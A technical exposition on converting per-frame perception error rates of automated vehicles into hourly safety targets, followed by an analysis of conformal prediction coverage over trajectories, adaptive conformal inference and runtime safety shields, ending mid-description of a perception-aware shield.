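Engineers measure perception errors per frame, but official safety targets for aircraft and vehicles are mostly limits per hour. To convert one into the other, an engineer needs to know the frame rate, how many frames a typical error lasts, and how often errors occur in situations where they could cause a crash.

### Units and official targets

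A failure rate is the expected number of failures per hour or per kilometre, so it can exceed 1, whereas a probability refers to a particular occasion and is at most 1. In *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing*, Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025) warn that people often use the two interchangeably. They also describe the probability of failure per demand, where a demand can be a traffic scenario, a trip or a mission.

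Suppose an emergency brake fails once in every 10,000 uses, and a car uses it twice every 100 hours. The failure rate is then 2 × 10⁻⁶ per hour. At a constant rate $\lambda$, the probability of at least one failure in $t$ hours is $1-e^{-\lambda t}$, which is about 2% for this brake over 10,000 hours.

Aviation uses an "average probability per flight hour", which MathPages' *Probability for Regulatory Requirements* defines as the average probability of a failure on one flight divided by the average flight length. For equipment that works only once per flight, the result depends heavily on flight length. A landing system that fails on one landing in 100 million has a probability of 10⁻⁸ per flight hour on one-hour flights and 10⁻⁹ on ten-hour flights, although each landing is equally risky.

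The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), guidance from the US aviation regulator, sets limits that depend on how bad the effects of a failure would be:

| Effect of the failure | Limit per flight hour | Equivalent per step, at ten steps per second |
|---|---|---|
| Major: much smaller safety margins, possible injuries | 10⁻⁵ | 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| Hazardous: serious or fatal injuries to a few people | 10⁻⁷ | 2.8 × 10⁻¹² |
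| Catastrophic: multiple deaths | 10⁻⁹ | 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁴ |

MathPages explains that the strictest limit comes from requiring any one system to have less than a 1% chance of causing a catastrophic accident in 10 million flight hours. The FAA treats these numbers as guidelines, and meeting them may not be enough for approval. For example, the design must also ensure that no single failure can cause a catastrophe.

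The European Union's approval rules for automated road vehicles contain an indicative limit of 10⁻⁷ fatalities per hour of operation. The limit counts deaths, so a crash that kills two people counts twice. Manufacturers may use a different measure if they can show that the risk is not unreasonable compared with similar transport services.

### Multiplying by the frame rate

The simplest conversion is to multiply the error rate per frame by the number of frames in an hour. A detector that processes ten frames per second and misses an obstacle in 1% of them has 360 misses per hour. That is billions of times the EU's figure, but the comparison means little.

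One reason is that a single event can cover many frames. If a miss lasts ten frames on average, 360 missed frames are only 36 separate events. Berk, Kroll and colleagues (2017), in *Bayesian Test Design for Reliability Assessments of Safety-Relevant Environment Sensors*, therefore use a series of rates. The first, $\lambda_1$, is the hourly rate of strings of at least one error, $\lambda_2$ is the rate of strings of at least two, and so on. Each rate is the one before it multiplied by the chance that the string continues:

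$$\lambda_j = \lambda_{j-1} \times P(\text{another error} \mid j-1 \text{ errors in a row}).$$

Driver-assistance systems usually react only to information that stays consistent over several frames, so an error in one frame seldom affects the car. Berk and colleagues argue that engineers should care about the rate of errors that persist for two consecutive frames ($\lambda_2$), three ($\lambda_3$) or more.

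The other reason is that most errors are harmless, such as failing to detect a car that is pulling away. The conversion must therefore also include the probability that an error happens at a dangerous moment.

### The Intel–Mobileye model

Researchers at Intel and the driver-assistance company Mobileye included this chance in an early model of the mean time between failures, which is 1 divided by the failure rate. Oboril, Buerkle and colleagues (2022), in *MTBF Model for AVs*, count a collision as a failure. They distinguish errors that make the road seem more dangerous than it is, such as false alarms, from errors that make it seem safer, such as misses. For each speed range $i$, let $p_i$ be the share of driving time, $a_i$ and $m_i$ the hourly rates of false alarms and misses, and $A_i$ and $M_i$ the probabilities of being in a situation where each would cause a collision. The failure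 rate is

$$\lambda = \sum_i p_i\,(a_i A_i + m_i M_i).$$

They applied the model to cars following other cars on German motorways, using 150 hours of traffic filmed by drones. They left out false alarms because these rarely cause serious crashes in such traffic. Even a false alarm that made the car brake hard for a full second at 130 kilometres per hour would cause a serious collision only if the car behind were less than 20 metres away.

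For misses, a situation counts as dangerous if the car in front is braking, or if the two cars could collide within five seconds:

| Speed (km/h) | Share of driving time | Dangerous share of that time | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80–100 | 23.4% | 30.8% | 7.2% |
| 100–130 | 64.0% | 17.6% | 11.3% |
| 130–180 | 12.6% | 11.5% | 1.4% |

The products add up to 19.9%, so if misses are equally common at all speeds, about one in five occurs in a dangerous situation. A mean time between failures of 10⁶ hours then requires a miss rate of at most 10⁻⁶/0.199, or 5.0 × 10⁻⁶. For comparison, Oboril and colleagues estimate from accident statistics that human drivers on German motorways cause a crash with serious or fatal injuries about once every 130,000 hours.

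The paper's introduction rounds the requirement to "below 10⁻⁵" and gives no unit, but the results show that it is a rate per hour. At ten frames per second, 5.0 × 10⁻⁶ per hour is about 1.4 × 10⁻¹⁰ per frame. An engineer who mistook the hourly rate for a per-frame rate would allow 36,000 times too many errors.

Oboril and colleagues also ran the calculation in the other direction, starting from the errors of a laser-based detector on 1.4 hours of recordings. They found three serious misses, lasting 17 frames in total. Treating each frame as a new situation, they got about 12 misses per hour and a mean time between failures of about 25 minutes. Counting three events instead of 17 frames raises the mean time between failures to about 2.3 hours.

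Neither figure is a good estimate for a real car, because there were only three events, the detector was an academic one working alone, and the calculation assumed that every missed vehicle was standing still. The paper leaves the duration of errors for future work.

### Errors that coincide with danger

Multiplying the miss rate by the share of dangerous time assumes that misses are no more common in dangerous situations than in others. Oboril and colleagues state this assumption without testing it. Heavy rain could easily make it false by making other drivers brake suddenly and obscuring the sensors' view. Misses could also be less common in dangerous situations, because a car that is dangerously close is usually easier to detect than one far away.

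In the motorway example, assuming independence can understate the failure rate by at most a factor of five. Dangerous situations take up a fifth of the time, so under independence a fifth of the misses would occur in them. If every miss occurred in a dangerous situation, the permitted miss rate would fall from 5.0 × 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁶ per hour.

The factor is this small only because the definition of danger is so broad. That definition includes many situations in which a brief miss would not cause a crash. A narrower definition would be more realistic, but the result would depend much more on the independence assumption. If only one moment in 10,000 were dangerous, the failure rate could be up to 10,000 times higher than the multiplication implies.

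### Accident probability over a mission

In *Modelling road hazards and the effect on AV safety of hazardous failures* (2022), Popov, Buerkle and colleagues at City, University of London and Intel model a car that moves through a sequence of states until it has an accident. The car is either in normal traffic or facing a hazard, which it may perceive at once, perceive late or overlook. They estimated the timing of hazards from the same drone recordings. The gap between hazards averages 18 seconds and a hazard lasts about four seconds, so a car meets roughly 1.5 million hazards in 9,100 hours, or just over a year of non-stop driving.

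The probability of a perception failure in this model is per hazard, so it is a probability per demand. If the car initially overlooks one hazard in 10,000, the probability of an accident within 9,100 hours is almost 2%. At five in 10,000, it is 8%. The paper gives over 30% for one in 1,000, which seems too high because doubling the number of overlooked hazards should roughly double the accident rate, raising the probability from 8% to only about 15%.

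These results depend heavily on the chance that an overlooked hazard ends in an accident, which nobody measured. In the model, this chance is only about one in 10,000. A car that overlooks one hazard in 10,000 overlooks about 150 in 9,100 hours. If each of these had a one-in-100 chance of ending in an accident, the probability of an accident within that time would be almost 80%.

Popov and colleagues also report that it makes no visible difference how long the car overlooks a hazard. This result follows from the model, which fixes the chance of an accident in advance whether the hazard goes unnoticed for one second or ten, so it is not evidence that long misses are harmless.

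Changing the units also changes how safe the car seems. A probability of 2% over 9,100 hours is about 2.2 × 10⁻⁶ accidents per hour, well below the paper's human benchmark of one severe accident per 100,000 hours. Yet the paper concludes that the car compares unfavourably with human drivers, citing the distances they travel between deaths and between injuries. At motorway speed, the car would have one accident about every 50 million kilometres. That is more often than human drivers have a death (every hundreds of millions of kilometres) but less often than they have an injury (every several million), so the comparison depends on how severe the modelled accidents are.

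A later model, presented in *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections and their Effect on Safety* (Popov, Strigini and colleagues, 2025), covers city-style roads with junctions. It has eight driving states, one for each combination of speed (fast or slow), location (at a junction or between junctions) and braking (on or off). If the car overlooks one hazard in 1,000, the probability of an accident within 9,100 hours is about 0.1% for a serious accident and 0.12% for a minor one. If it overlooks one in 10,000, both probabilities are ten times lower.

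For the same chance of overlooking a hazard, the 2025 model's accident probability is almost a hundred times lower than the 2022 model's. The two models use different roads and different assumptions about what happens after a late detection, so the chance of overlooking a hazard is, by itself, a poor guide to the risk of an accident.

In the 2025 study, failures of the driving policy (the software that decides how to respond to a hazard) matter much more than perception failures. Even with perfect perception, a policy failure rate of 10⁻⁵ gives a probability of over 3% that an accident occurs within 9,100 hours. The difference depends on the chosen values, and the comparison is between a failure rate for the policy and a probability per hazard for perception.

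Both papers acknowledge that dangerous conditions may make perception worse. The models could represent this by giving each kind of hazard its own chance of being overlooked, but estimating those chances would take data on rare events.

### How much driving a target requires

Suppose a car completes $n$ independent steps without a violation. If the violation probability per step were $p$, the chance of such a clean record would be $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives the highest $p$ that is still compatible with the record at 95% confidence:

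$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

At ten steps per second, a 99% chance of an hour without violations requires a violation probability of at most about 2.8 × 10⁻⁷ per step. Supporting that limit takes about 10.7 million steps without a violation, or about 300 hours.

A per-step limit takes more testing to establish when errors cluster. If errors come in strings of ten frames on average, a test of $n$ frames with no errors mainly limits how often strings begin, and the limit on the error rate is about $30/n$. Supporting an error rate of 2.8 × 10⁻⁷ per frame then takes about 3,000 hours of error-free testing.

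An engineer who needs only the hourly figure can avoid part of this problem by counting whole drives. If 300 independent one-hour drives finish without a violation, the chance of a violation in an hour is at most 1% with 95% confidence, regardless of how errors cluster within a drive. This takes the same 300 hours as the calculation that assumes independent steps. The drives must still represent later use, and 300 drives in the same week's weather are not independent.

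Official targets require far more driving. By the same rule, showing that the failure rate is below 10⁻⁷ per hour takes 30 million hours without a failure. Berk and colleagues get 19.2 million hours for perception errors with a Bayesian method, which starts from an assumption about the error rate and updates it with the test results. With a different starting assumption, the method gives 30 million again. Even 19.2 million hours would take 1,000 cars more than two years of driving day and night, and after a single error in that time, the test would only support a limit of 2 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, twice the target.

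Testing selected dangerous scenarios takes less driving, but each result is a probability per scenario. Zhao and colleagues weight these probabilities by how often each scenario occurs in real traffic. If a car passes 300 tests in which another vehicle cuts in front of it, the upper limit on its probability of failure is 1% per cut-in. At one cut-in per hour, that limit becomes 0.01 failures per hour. Even if there is only one death per thousand failures, the limit is 0.00001 deaths per hour, which is 100 times the EU's indicative figure.

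Manufacturers can also split a target into parts and test each part separately. The JRC, the European Commission's research service, accepts this in its guidance on the EU rules if a failure requires several weaknesses to occur at once and they are to some degree statistically independent. That independence is hard to prove, as Gottschalk and colleagues found for pairs of detectors.

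## Conformal prediction: coverage at one step and over a whole trajectory

Conformal prediction uses a predictor's past errors to put a margin around its next prediction, and it works with any predictor, including a neural network. In the basic method, the margin holds with a chosen probability at one step. Protecting a whole run requires the margins at every step to hold at once, which takes more data, wider margins or stronger assumptions.

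A planner can use these margins to avoid collisions. In *Safe Planning in Dynamic Environments using Conformal Prediction* (2022), a controller predicts the paths of moving obstacles, puts a margin around each predicted position and looks for a route outside all the margins. If it finds one, the robot can collide only if an obstacle leaves its margin. The probability that every obstacle stays within its margin at every step (trajectory-level coverage) is therefore a lower bound on the probability that the robot completes those steps without a collision.

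### Split conformal prediction

The most common version, split conformal prediction, keeps the data for training the predictor separate from the data for measuring its errors:

1. Train the predictor, then leave it unchanged.
2. Run it on $n$ separate calibration cases and give each a nonconformity score $R_i$, such as the distance between a pedestrian's predicted and true positions.
3. Choose an acceptable miss rate $\alpha$ and compute $k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$, rounding up. Let $q$ be the $k$-th smallest score. If $k$ is larger than $n$, $q$ is infinite.
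4. For a new case, the prediction set contains every position within a distance $q$ of the predicted one.

With 99 calibration cases and a 5% miss rate, $k$ is 95, so the margin is the 95th smallest of the 99 errors.

The proof needs only one assumption, called exchangeability: rearranging the calibration cases and the new case must not change their joint probability. Independent draws from the same distribution satisfy it. Add the new case's score to the $n$ calibration scores, and suppose that no two are equal. Since every order is equally likely, the new score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to $n+1$. It is at most $q$ exactly when its rank is at most $k$, so

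$$P(R_{n+1} \le q) = \frac{k}{n+1} \ge 1-\alpha.$$

Ties can only raise this probability. The proof doesn't require an accurate predictor, because a poor one gets a wide margin. Without ties, the coverage exceeds the target by at most $1/(n+1)$, as Weisman, Shlezinger and Laufer-Goldshtein (2026) point out in *Conformalized Kalman Filters for State Estimation with Trustworthy Confidence Regions*.

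The probability is an average over calibration sets as well as new cases. With only 19 calibration cases and a 5% miss rate, $q$ is the largest of the 19 scores. If all 19 scores come from the lowest 90% of possible errors, which happens with probability 0.9¹⁹, or about 13.5%, the margin covers less than 90% of new cases. With 999 calibration cases, coverage is very likely to be within 1.5 percentage points of 95%.

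### Coverage at every step

The steps of a single run are not exchangeable, because each position depends on the one before. Engineers can avoid this problem by using whole recorded trajectories as calibration cases. For predictions up to 50 steps ahead, each trajectory provides one score per step. Calibrating each step separately gives 50 margins, each of which holds with probability 95%.

As with marginal violation rates, per-step coverage alone doesn't determine the probability for the whole trajectory. If the prediction region at each of 50 steps has 95% coverage, the probability that all 50 contain the true value can be anywhere from zero to 95%. If misses are independent, it is about 7.7%.

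Bakhtiaridoust, Baumann and Deka (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification via Invariant-Measure Conformal Prediction*, measured this gap in a simulated system with predictions five steps ahead. With a separate margin for each step and a target of 97.5%, coverage at the last step was 97.5%, but only 88.7% of trajectories stayed inside the margins at all five steps. That is close to the 88.1% expected if misses at different steps were independent. Using the one-step margin at all five steps covered only 35.2% of trajectories.

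### Splitting the allowed error

By the union bound, calibrating each of the $T$ steps for a miss rate of $\alpha/T$ covers the whole trajectory with probability at least $1-\alpha$. For 50 steps and a 5% target miss rate over the trajectory, each step may miss only 0.1% of the time.

This requires a lot of data. The margin is finite only if $k$ is at most $n$, which means

$$n \ge \frac{T}{\alpha} - 1.$$

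A 5% target over 50 steps requires at least 999 trajectories. With exactly 999, the margin at each step is the largest error in the data, so a single unusual recording can determine it. Covering an hour-long run of 36,000 steps would take 719,999 hour-long recordings, or about 82 years of continuous driving.

*Robust Koopman Control Barrier Filters for Safe Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning* (Kushwaha and Biron, 2026) describes a filter that corrects the actions of simulated robots. The filter adds a safety margin for errors in its model of the robot. Kushwaha and Biron calibrate this margin on 2,000 recorded errors, so the lowest miss rate the method can support is about one in 2,000. The bound for a whole run therefore guarantees nothing once the number of steps times the number of safety constraints reaches 2,000.

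In a run of 1,000 steps with two constraints, if the chance of any margin failing must stay below 2%, each may fail with a probability of only one in 100,000. The method then sets the margin to the 2,001st smallest of 2,000 errors, which does not exist, so the margin is infinite and no action can satisfy the constraints. Kushwaha and Biron estimate that a useful guarantee for 1,000 steps would need about 100,000 calibration points.

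Too little data can also explain some very wide margins in published comparisons. Zhou, Lindemann and Sesia (2024), in *Conformalized Adaptive Forecasting of Heterogeneous Trajectories*, found that splitting the error across steps made the margins too wide to be informative. In one set of simulations, they predicted 100 steps with a 10% error target using 500 calibration trajectories, fewer than the 999 the formula requires.

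### One score for each trajectory

A method that needs far less data gives each trajectory a single score, its largest error at any step:

$$R^{(i)} = \max\bigl(R^{(i)}_1, \dots, R^{(i)}_T\bigr).$$

If whole trajectories are exchangeable, these scores are too, and the usual proof applies. With probability at least $1-\alpha$, the new trajectory's largest error is at most $q$, so its error is at most $q$ at every step. Errors within a trajectory can depend on each other in any way.

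Weisman and her co-authors note that the margin is finite once there are at least $(1-\alpha)/\alpha$ trajectories. A 5% target therefore requires 19 trajectories, whether each has 50 steps or 50,000. That is enough for the guarantee, but the earlier calculation shows how much actual coverage could vary between calibration sets.

The drawback is that the margin is equally wide at every step. Prediction errors usually grow with distance into the future, so the last steps determine the margin for all of them. Suppose a pedestrian predictor is never off by more than 0.3 metres at the first step, a tenth of a second ahead, but is off by more than 3 metres at the last step in 5% of trajectories. Even if errors at the steps in between never exceed 3 metres, a 95% guarantee over the whole trajectory requires a robot to stay 3 metres from the pedestrian's predicted position at every step, including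 the first.

Cleaveland, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Conformal Prediction Regions for Time Series using Linear Complementarity Programming*, reduce this waste by weighting the errors before taking the largest:

$$R = \max(w_1 R_1, \dots, w_T R_T).$$

If $C$ is the calibrated limit on this score, the margin at step $t$ is $C/w_t$. In the pedestrian example, if the first step's weight is ten times the last step's, the margin is 0.3 metres at the first step and 3 metres at the last.

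Cleaveland and colleagues use one set of trajectories to choose weights that add up to one and make the calibrated limit as small as possible. They then compute the final limit on another set. Using the same trajectories for both steps would tailor the weights to the calibration data but not to the new trajectory, which would break exchangeability. On pedestrian paths and the altitude of an F-16 fighter jet, the weighted margins were much smaller than those from splitting the error.

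The weights add up to one, so the reciprocals of the margins add up to $1/C$. Choosing weights to make $C$ small therefore mainly favours very tight margins at the steps that are easiest to predict, and does not minimise the average margin. Different weights might suit a planner for which the distant future matters most.

Another option is to scale each error by the predictor's own estimate of its uncertainty, so that margins vary with the situation as well as the step. Weisman and her co-authors do this with Kalman filters, which estimate a moving system's state from noisy measurements and track how uncertain the estimate is. They tested several methods on simulated 100-step trajectories, with a target of 5% for the share of trajectories with at least one miss. The table gives this share for each method and the average interval width relative to the filter's own uncalibrated intervals.

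| Method | Trajectories available | Misses, linear system | Width | Misses, nonlinear system | Width |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error split over steps, scaled by the filter | 10,000 | 3.1% | 1.02 | 5.0% | 1.54 |
| Largest error, scaled by the filter | 1,000 | 5.0% | 0.96 | 4.7% | 1.54 |
| Largest error, same width at every step | 1,000 | 4.9% | 0.98 | 4.6% | 1.55 |
| Largest error, weighted by step | 1,000 | 0.4% | 1.35 | 1.9% | 1.95 |
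| Largest error, limits learned from the filter's output | 1,000 | 4.8% | 1.16 | 4.9% | 1.16 |

The uncalibrated intervals missed 3.4% of trajectories in the linear system but 67.5% in the nonlinear one, so calibration was essential there. Splitting the error, with ten times as much data, gave intervals hardly wider than those from the largest-error method. When there is enough data and misses at different steps seldom coincide, the union bound adds little width to the intervals.

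The weighted method produced the widest intervals. Weisman and her co-authors attribute this to setting aside a tenth of the data to choose the weights, but that can't be the whole explanation. Calibration on several hundred trajectories should bring the miss rate close to 5% whatever the weights, and it was far lower in both systems. Something else in the implementation probably made the intervals too wide, so this comparison is weak evidence against weighting.

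### Beyond the calibrated horizon

A margin calibrated on 100-step trajectories carries no guarantee beyond step 100. Weisman and her co-authors list this as an open problem for their method, because extending the guarantee would require extrapolating how the errors change over time.

Bakhtiaridoust and his co-authors avoid the problem for systems that settle into a steady pattern. A probability distribution over states is *invariant* if a system whose starting state is drawn from it has the same distribution at every later step. They draw calibration states independently from this distribution, let the system take one step from each, and calibrate a margin for the one-step prediction error. If a run also starts from the invariant distribution, its state at every later step has the same distribution as the calibration states. The margin then holds with probability $1-\alpha$ at any given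 step, provided each prediction starts from the true current state.

This guarantee still applies to each step separately, with no limit on the number of steps. Over $k$ steps, the union bound gives simultaneous coverage of at least $1-k\alpha$.

They also extend the margin to predictions several steps ahead. Suppose a change in the predictor's input never changes its output by more than $L$ times as much. An error then grows by at most a factor of $L$ at each step, and a new one-step error adds to it. If every one-step error is at most $q$, the total error after $j$ steps is at most

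$$q\,(1 + L + L^2 + \dots + L^{j-1}).$$

If $L$ is below one, this margin levels off at $q/(1-L)$. If $L$ is above one, it grows geometrically.

In the five-step experiment, the methods compared as follows:

| Method | Guaranteed coverage of all five steps | Measured coverage | Average margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate margin for each step | 87.5% | 88.7% | 2.327 |
| Largest error in each trajectory | 97.5% | 97.5% | 3.014 |
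| Invariant distribution | 87.5% | 89.1% | 0.386 |

The invariant method's margin is almost eight times smaller than the largest-error margin, but it meets a weaker requirement. The invariant method may miss on 2.5% of steps. In this simulated system, a shock of size 3 occurs on 2.2% of steps, so the method's margin doesn't have to cover the shocks. About 11% of five-step trajectories contain a shock, which accounts for nearly all of the invariant method's misses. The largest-error method may miss only 2.5% of trajectories, so its margin has to cover the shocks.

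To guarantee 97.5% coverage over all five steps, the invariant method could miss on only 0.5% of steps, which would require a one-step margin of about 3. In this experiment, allowing for error growth multiplies that margin by about three on average, so the average margin would be around 9. At equal guarantees, the largest-error method would therefore probably have the smaller margin here.

Coverage also depends on which states are used for calibration. With a 97.5% target for one-step predictions, independent draws from the invariant distribution gave 97.5% coverage. Drawing states only from a region without shocks lowered it to 95.4%. Consecutive states from one run gave 92.5% on average, with a standard deviation of about 7 percentage points between repeats. States from a short run that began far from the system's usual behaviour gave 81.5%.

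In another approach to longer horizons, Ma, Kantaros and colleagues (2026, *Conformal Reachability for Safe Control in Unknown Environments*) learn a model that predicts the next state from the current one, and use conformal prediction to put an interval around its error. They then compute all the states the system could reach if every error stayed within its interval, and check that none is unsafe. Because the model works one step at a time, they can choose the horizon after training it. But the set of reachable states tends to grow with each step, so the check may fail on a long horizon even if the system is safe.

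### When the controller changes the data

Exchangeability is hardest to defend when a controller uses the margins. The calibration trajectories come from runs with an earlier controller or with none. A robot that steers around the margins behaves differently, and people nearby may respond. For example, pedestrians who learn that a robot always gives way may start walking in front of it, and a predictor that was accurate on the old recordings could then be wrong more often.

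Many planning papers assume that the robot's movements do not influence the obstacles' future behaviour. Yang, Lee and Han (2025) state this assumption explicitly in *Heterogeneous Predictor-based Risk-Aware Planning with Conformal Prediction in Dense, Uncertain Environments*, and explain that it keeps the data distribution from shifting and so preserves the coverage guarantee. The assumption is reasonable for a train on a fixed timetable but doubtful for a crowd.

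The distribution can shift even without other people, because a new controller takes the machine to different states. Kushwaha and Biron calibrate their margin once, on runs with random actions or a simple controller, while the learned controller keeps changing during training. They acknowledge that this generally violates exchangeability and recommend checking the actual errors against the margin as training proceeds. For the invariant method, Bakhtiaridoust and co-authors warn that a new control policy can change the long-run distribution and invalidate the old calibration.

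Such a controller can still perform well in tests. Kushwaha and Biron's filter had no violations in simulated tasks where a cart balances a pole, even though its conformal guarantee for whole runs was vacuous. On harder walking and running tasks, the filter reduced violations only in some settings.

One correction for a shift in the data gives more weight to calibration cases that are more likely under the new conditions. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, note that this requires an accurate estimate of how much each case's likelihood has changed. It also requires the relation between inputs and outcomes to stay the same, which would not hold if pedestrians changed their behaviour. Another correction widens the margin enough to cover any distribution within a stated distance of the old one, but engineers must know how large the shift could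 be.

Engineers could also record new trajectories with the new controller and recalibrate. Recalibrating changes the margins, which changes the controller's behaviour again. They can avoid this loop by keeping the margins fixed and counting how many new runs stay inside them. The count is valid evidence for that exact controller under the conditions tested, though it may show that the margins are too narrow.

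### Adapting the margins during a run

Gibbs and Candès take a different route, called adaptive conformal inference, which needs no assumption about the data. It widens the prediction set after a miss and narrows it after a success. Let $\alpha_t$ be the miss rate that the set at step $t$ aims for, based on earlier scores, and let $\text{err}_t$ be 1 if the set misses and 0 if it does not. After each step, the method applies the update

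$$\alpha_{t+1} = \alpha_t + \gamma(\alpha - \text{err}_t),$$

where $\alpha$ is the target miss rate and $\gamma$ is a step size that controls how fast the sets adapt.

If $\alpha_t$ falls below zero, the set contains every possible value and cannot miss, so $\alpha_t$ rises at the next step. If it goes above one, the set is empty and must miss, so $\alpha_t$ falls. It therefore always stays between $-\gamma$ and $1+\gamma$. Adding up the updates over $T$ steps gives

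$$\alpha_{T+1} = \alpha_1 + \gamma\,(\alpha T - \text{number of misses}).$$

Because the left side can't go far in either direction, the number of misses can't stray far from $\alpha T$. Gibbs and Candès prove that the fraction of misses differs from $\alpha$ by at most

$$\frac{\max(\alpha_1, 1-\alpha_1) + \gamma}{\gamma T}.$$

This difference shrinks to zero as the run gets longer, whatever the data. For a 5% target, a starting value of 5%, the paper's step size of 0.005, and 1,000 steps, the bound on it is about 19 percentage points, which would allow 241 misses. That bound applies to both too few and too many misses, and the equation above gives a much tighter upper limit. Since $\alpha_{T+1}$ is at least $-0.005$, there can be at most 61 misses, 11 more than the target of 50.

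The limit restricts the total number of misses but not when they happen. With these settings, each success raises $\alpha_t$ by 0.00025 and each miss lowers it by 0.00475, so it takes 19 successes to offset one miss. If a car's prediction errors keep shrinking over 950 steps of easy road, so that every set succeeds, $\alpha_t$ rises from 5% to almost 29%, which makes the sets much too narrow for the steps that follow.

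The car then enters fog, where every error is larger than any before. At ten steps per second, the next 50 sets all miss over five seconds. The miss rate over all 1,000 steps is exactly 5%, and $\alpha_t$ is back where it started.

A more typical stretch of easy road would include some misses, which would keep $\alpha_t$ near 5%. The fog could then cause about 11 misses in a row before $\alpha_t$ fell below zero, at which point the set would cover everything and leave the planner no safe route. A larger step size shortens the run of misses, but Gibbs and Candès warn that it makes the sets fluctuate between too wide and too narrow.

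In a test on share prices, the method predicted daily volatility with a 90% coverage target. Its coverage, averaged over two-year windows, stayed close to 90%. A version that never adapted missed this target badly for the mortgage company Fannie Mae during the 2008 financial crisis.

*Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) describes average coverage over time as a weaker guarantee, suited to data that may shift in unknown ways. Cleaveland and colleagues consider it insufficient for safety-critical uses such as self-driving cars.

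Adaptive methods also need the true value after each prediction. A robot can often provide this by measuring a pedestrian's position a moment later, but if its sensors never detect the pedestrian, the method can't make a correction. Weisman and her co-authors rule out adaptive methods for their filters because the true state that the filters estimate stays hidden.

### Easy and hard trajectories

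Trajectory-level coverage is an average over trajectories, so it can be high even when a method fails on all the hard ones. Zhou and his co-authors give the example of pedestrians crossing a street at night, 90% of them sober and 10% drunk. A method that covers every sober pedestrian and no drunk one has 90% coverage, even though a car most needs to allow for the drunk ones.

A car can't tell in advance who is drunk, but it can see that its predictions for someone keep failing. Zhou and his co-authors therefore combine adaptive sets with calibration on whole trajectories:

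1. Run the adaptive method on each calibration trajectory, which gives wider sets to people who are hard to predict.
2. Record the largest distance by which each trajectory leaves its sets.
3. Apply split conformal prediction to these distances, and widen a new trajectory's sets by the result at every step.

The final calibration step restores the guarantee for whole trajectories, because each trajectory again has one exchangeable score. Since this step only widens the sets, it also preserves the adaptive method's long-run limit on misses for each trajectory. A variant widens the sets in proportion to their current size, which adds more room for erratic walkers.

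They tested the combination on simulated data, including 1,291 pedestrians followed for 20 steps, with extra noise added to the paths of 10% of them. All the methods reached the 90% target overall. The combination covered more of the hard trajectories than a method that gives every trajectory the same margins, and in the tests on artificial trajectories its sets were also narrower on average. Splitting the error over steps produced sets too wide to be useful, which is the only reason it appeared to cover the hard trajectories best.

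The improvement for hard trajectories is an experimental result; the theorem still guarantees coverage only on average over all trajectories. The first few steps are also a weak point, because the sets widen only after a prediction has failed. If someone lurches into the road without warning, the car's prediction sets will not have widened yet.

### A combined guarantee for world models

*When World Models Lie* (Cao and Bansal, 2026) combines the two kinds of calibration differently, for robots that rely on a world model. A world model is a neural network that predicts, in compressed form, how the robot's surroundings will change after an action. A separate network judges whether the predicted state is safe, so a wrong prediction can make a dangerous action look harmless.

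At each step, the adaptive method compares the model's prediction with the state inferred from the next camera image and turns these errors into a radius $q_t$. The robot judges an action by the worst state within that radius of the prediction. To keep the radius from growing without limit, the method caps it at $q_{\max}$, which is calibrated on whole trajectories. Each calibration run provides a level that the error exceeds on at most a fraction $\alpha_{\text{traj}}$ of the steps. Split conformal prediction on these levels, with a miss rate of $\alpha_{\text{cal}}$, then gives $q_{\max}$.

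An error $e_t$ that exceeds the capped radius must exceed either $q_t$ or $q_{\max}$. Adding the limits on the two kinds of miss gives

$$P\Bigl(\text{fraction of steps with } e_t > \min(q_t, q_{\max}) \le \alpha + \alpha_{\text{traj}} + r_T\Bigr) \ge 1-\alpha_{\text{cal}},$$

where $r_T$ is Gibbs and Candès's bound for a run of $T$ steps, with $\alpha_1 = \alpha$.

The outer probability concerns whole runs, but the event inside it still concerns an average over the steps of a run. In their simulations with a robot arm, Cao and Bansal used $\alpha$ = 20%, $\alpha_{\text{traj}}$ = 10% and $\alpha_{\text{cal}}$ = 5%. For a very long run, the theorem guarantees with 95% probability that the error exceeds the radius on at most 30% of steps. For a run of 100 steps, the step size they used raises this limit by 17 percentage points. Their settings for the physical robot give a limit of 45% on a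 long run, with a probability of only 75%. The theorem also allows all of these misses to fall in the most dangerous part of the task.

The experimental results were much better than these limits suggest. In the simulated task, the arm had to put a globe on a shelf without knocking over a vase. With the world model's ordinary errors, the method had the fewest failures of those compared and a similar success rate. When Cao and Bansal made the model's predictions less accurate, a rival method failed less often but left many more tasks unfinished.

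They replayed recorded movements on the physical robot, which had to tip a tomato from a dustpan into a bin, and checked whether each method intervened before a failure. When the camera images arrived late, the best competing method prevented half as many failures as theirs.

Cao and Bansal state that their method gives no formal guarantee of safety, since the theorem covers only prediction errors. They also acknowledge that the filter can break the exchangeability the theorem depends on. When the filter takes over to prevent a failure, the robot makes recovery movements that may not appear in any calibration run.

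## Runtime filters: from a limit on each action to a limit on the episode

A shield is a runtime filter that checks each action a controller proposes and replaces those that are too risky. Many shields compare each action's risk with a fixed threshold. At best, this limits the hazard at each step, so the risk over the whole episode still grows with the number of steps. To limit the episode's risk, a filter has to track risk across the run.

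### Why a threshold on each action is not enough

*Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example. A machine passes through three states. In each of the first two, it can choose a cautious action with no immediate risk or a risky one with a 10% chance of a violation. The third state carries an unavoidable 10% risk. The chance of a violation during the episode is 10% if the machine takes no risky actions, 19% if it takes one and 27.1% if it takes two.

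An episode limit of 20% allows one risky action but not two. A shield that considers each action separately can't enforce that limit. In both states, the risky action raises the lowest achievable risk from 10% to 19%, so a threshold that allows it in one state also allows it in the other. With ten such choices, the episode risk could reach 69%.

### A shield for uncertain perception

In that example, the shield at least knows which state the machine is in. Scarbro and Mangal (2026), in *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, build a shield for machines that have only a neural network's output to go by. It works in four steps:

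1. Before the run, list the acceptable actions for each true state. An action is acceptable if the next state stays in the safe set with probability at least $\gamma$.
2. From labelled images, compute a Clopper–Pearson interval for each of the network's error probabilities.
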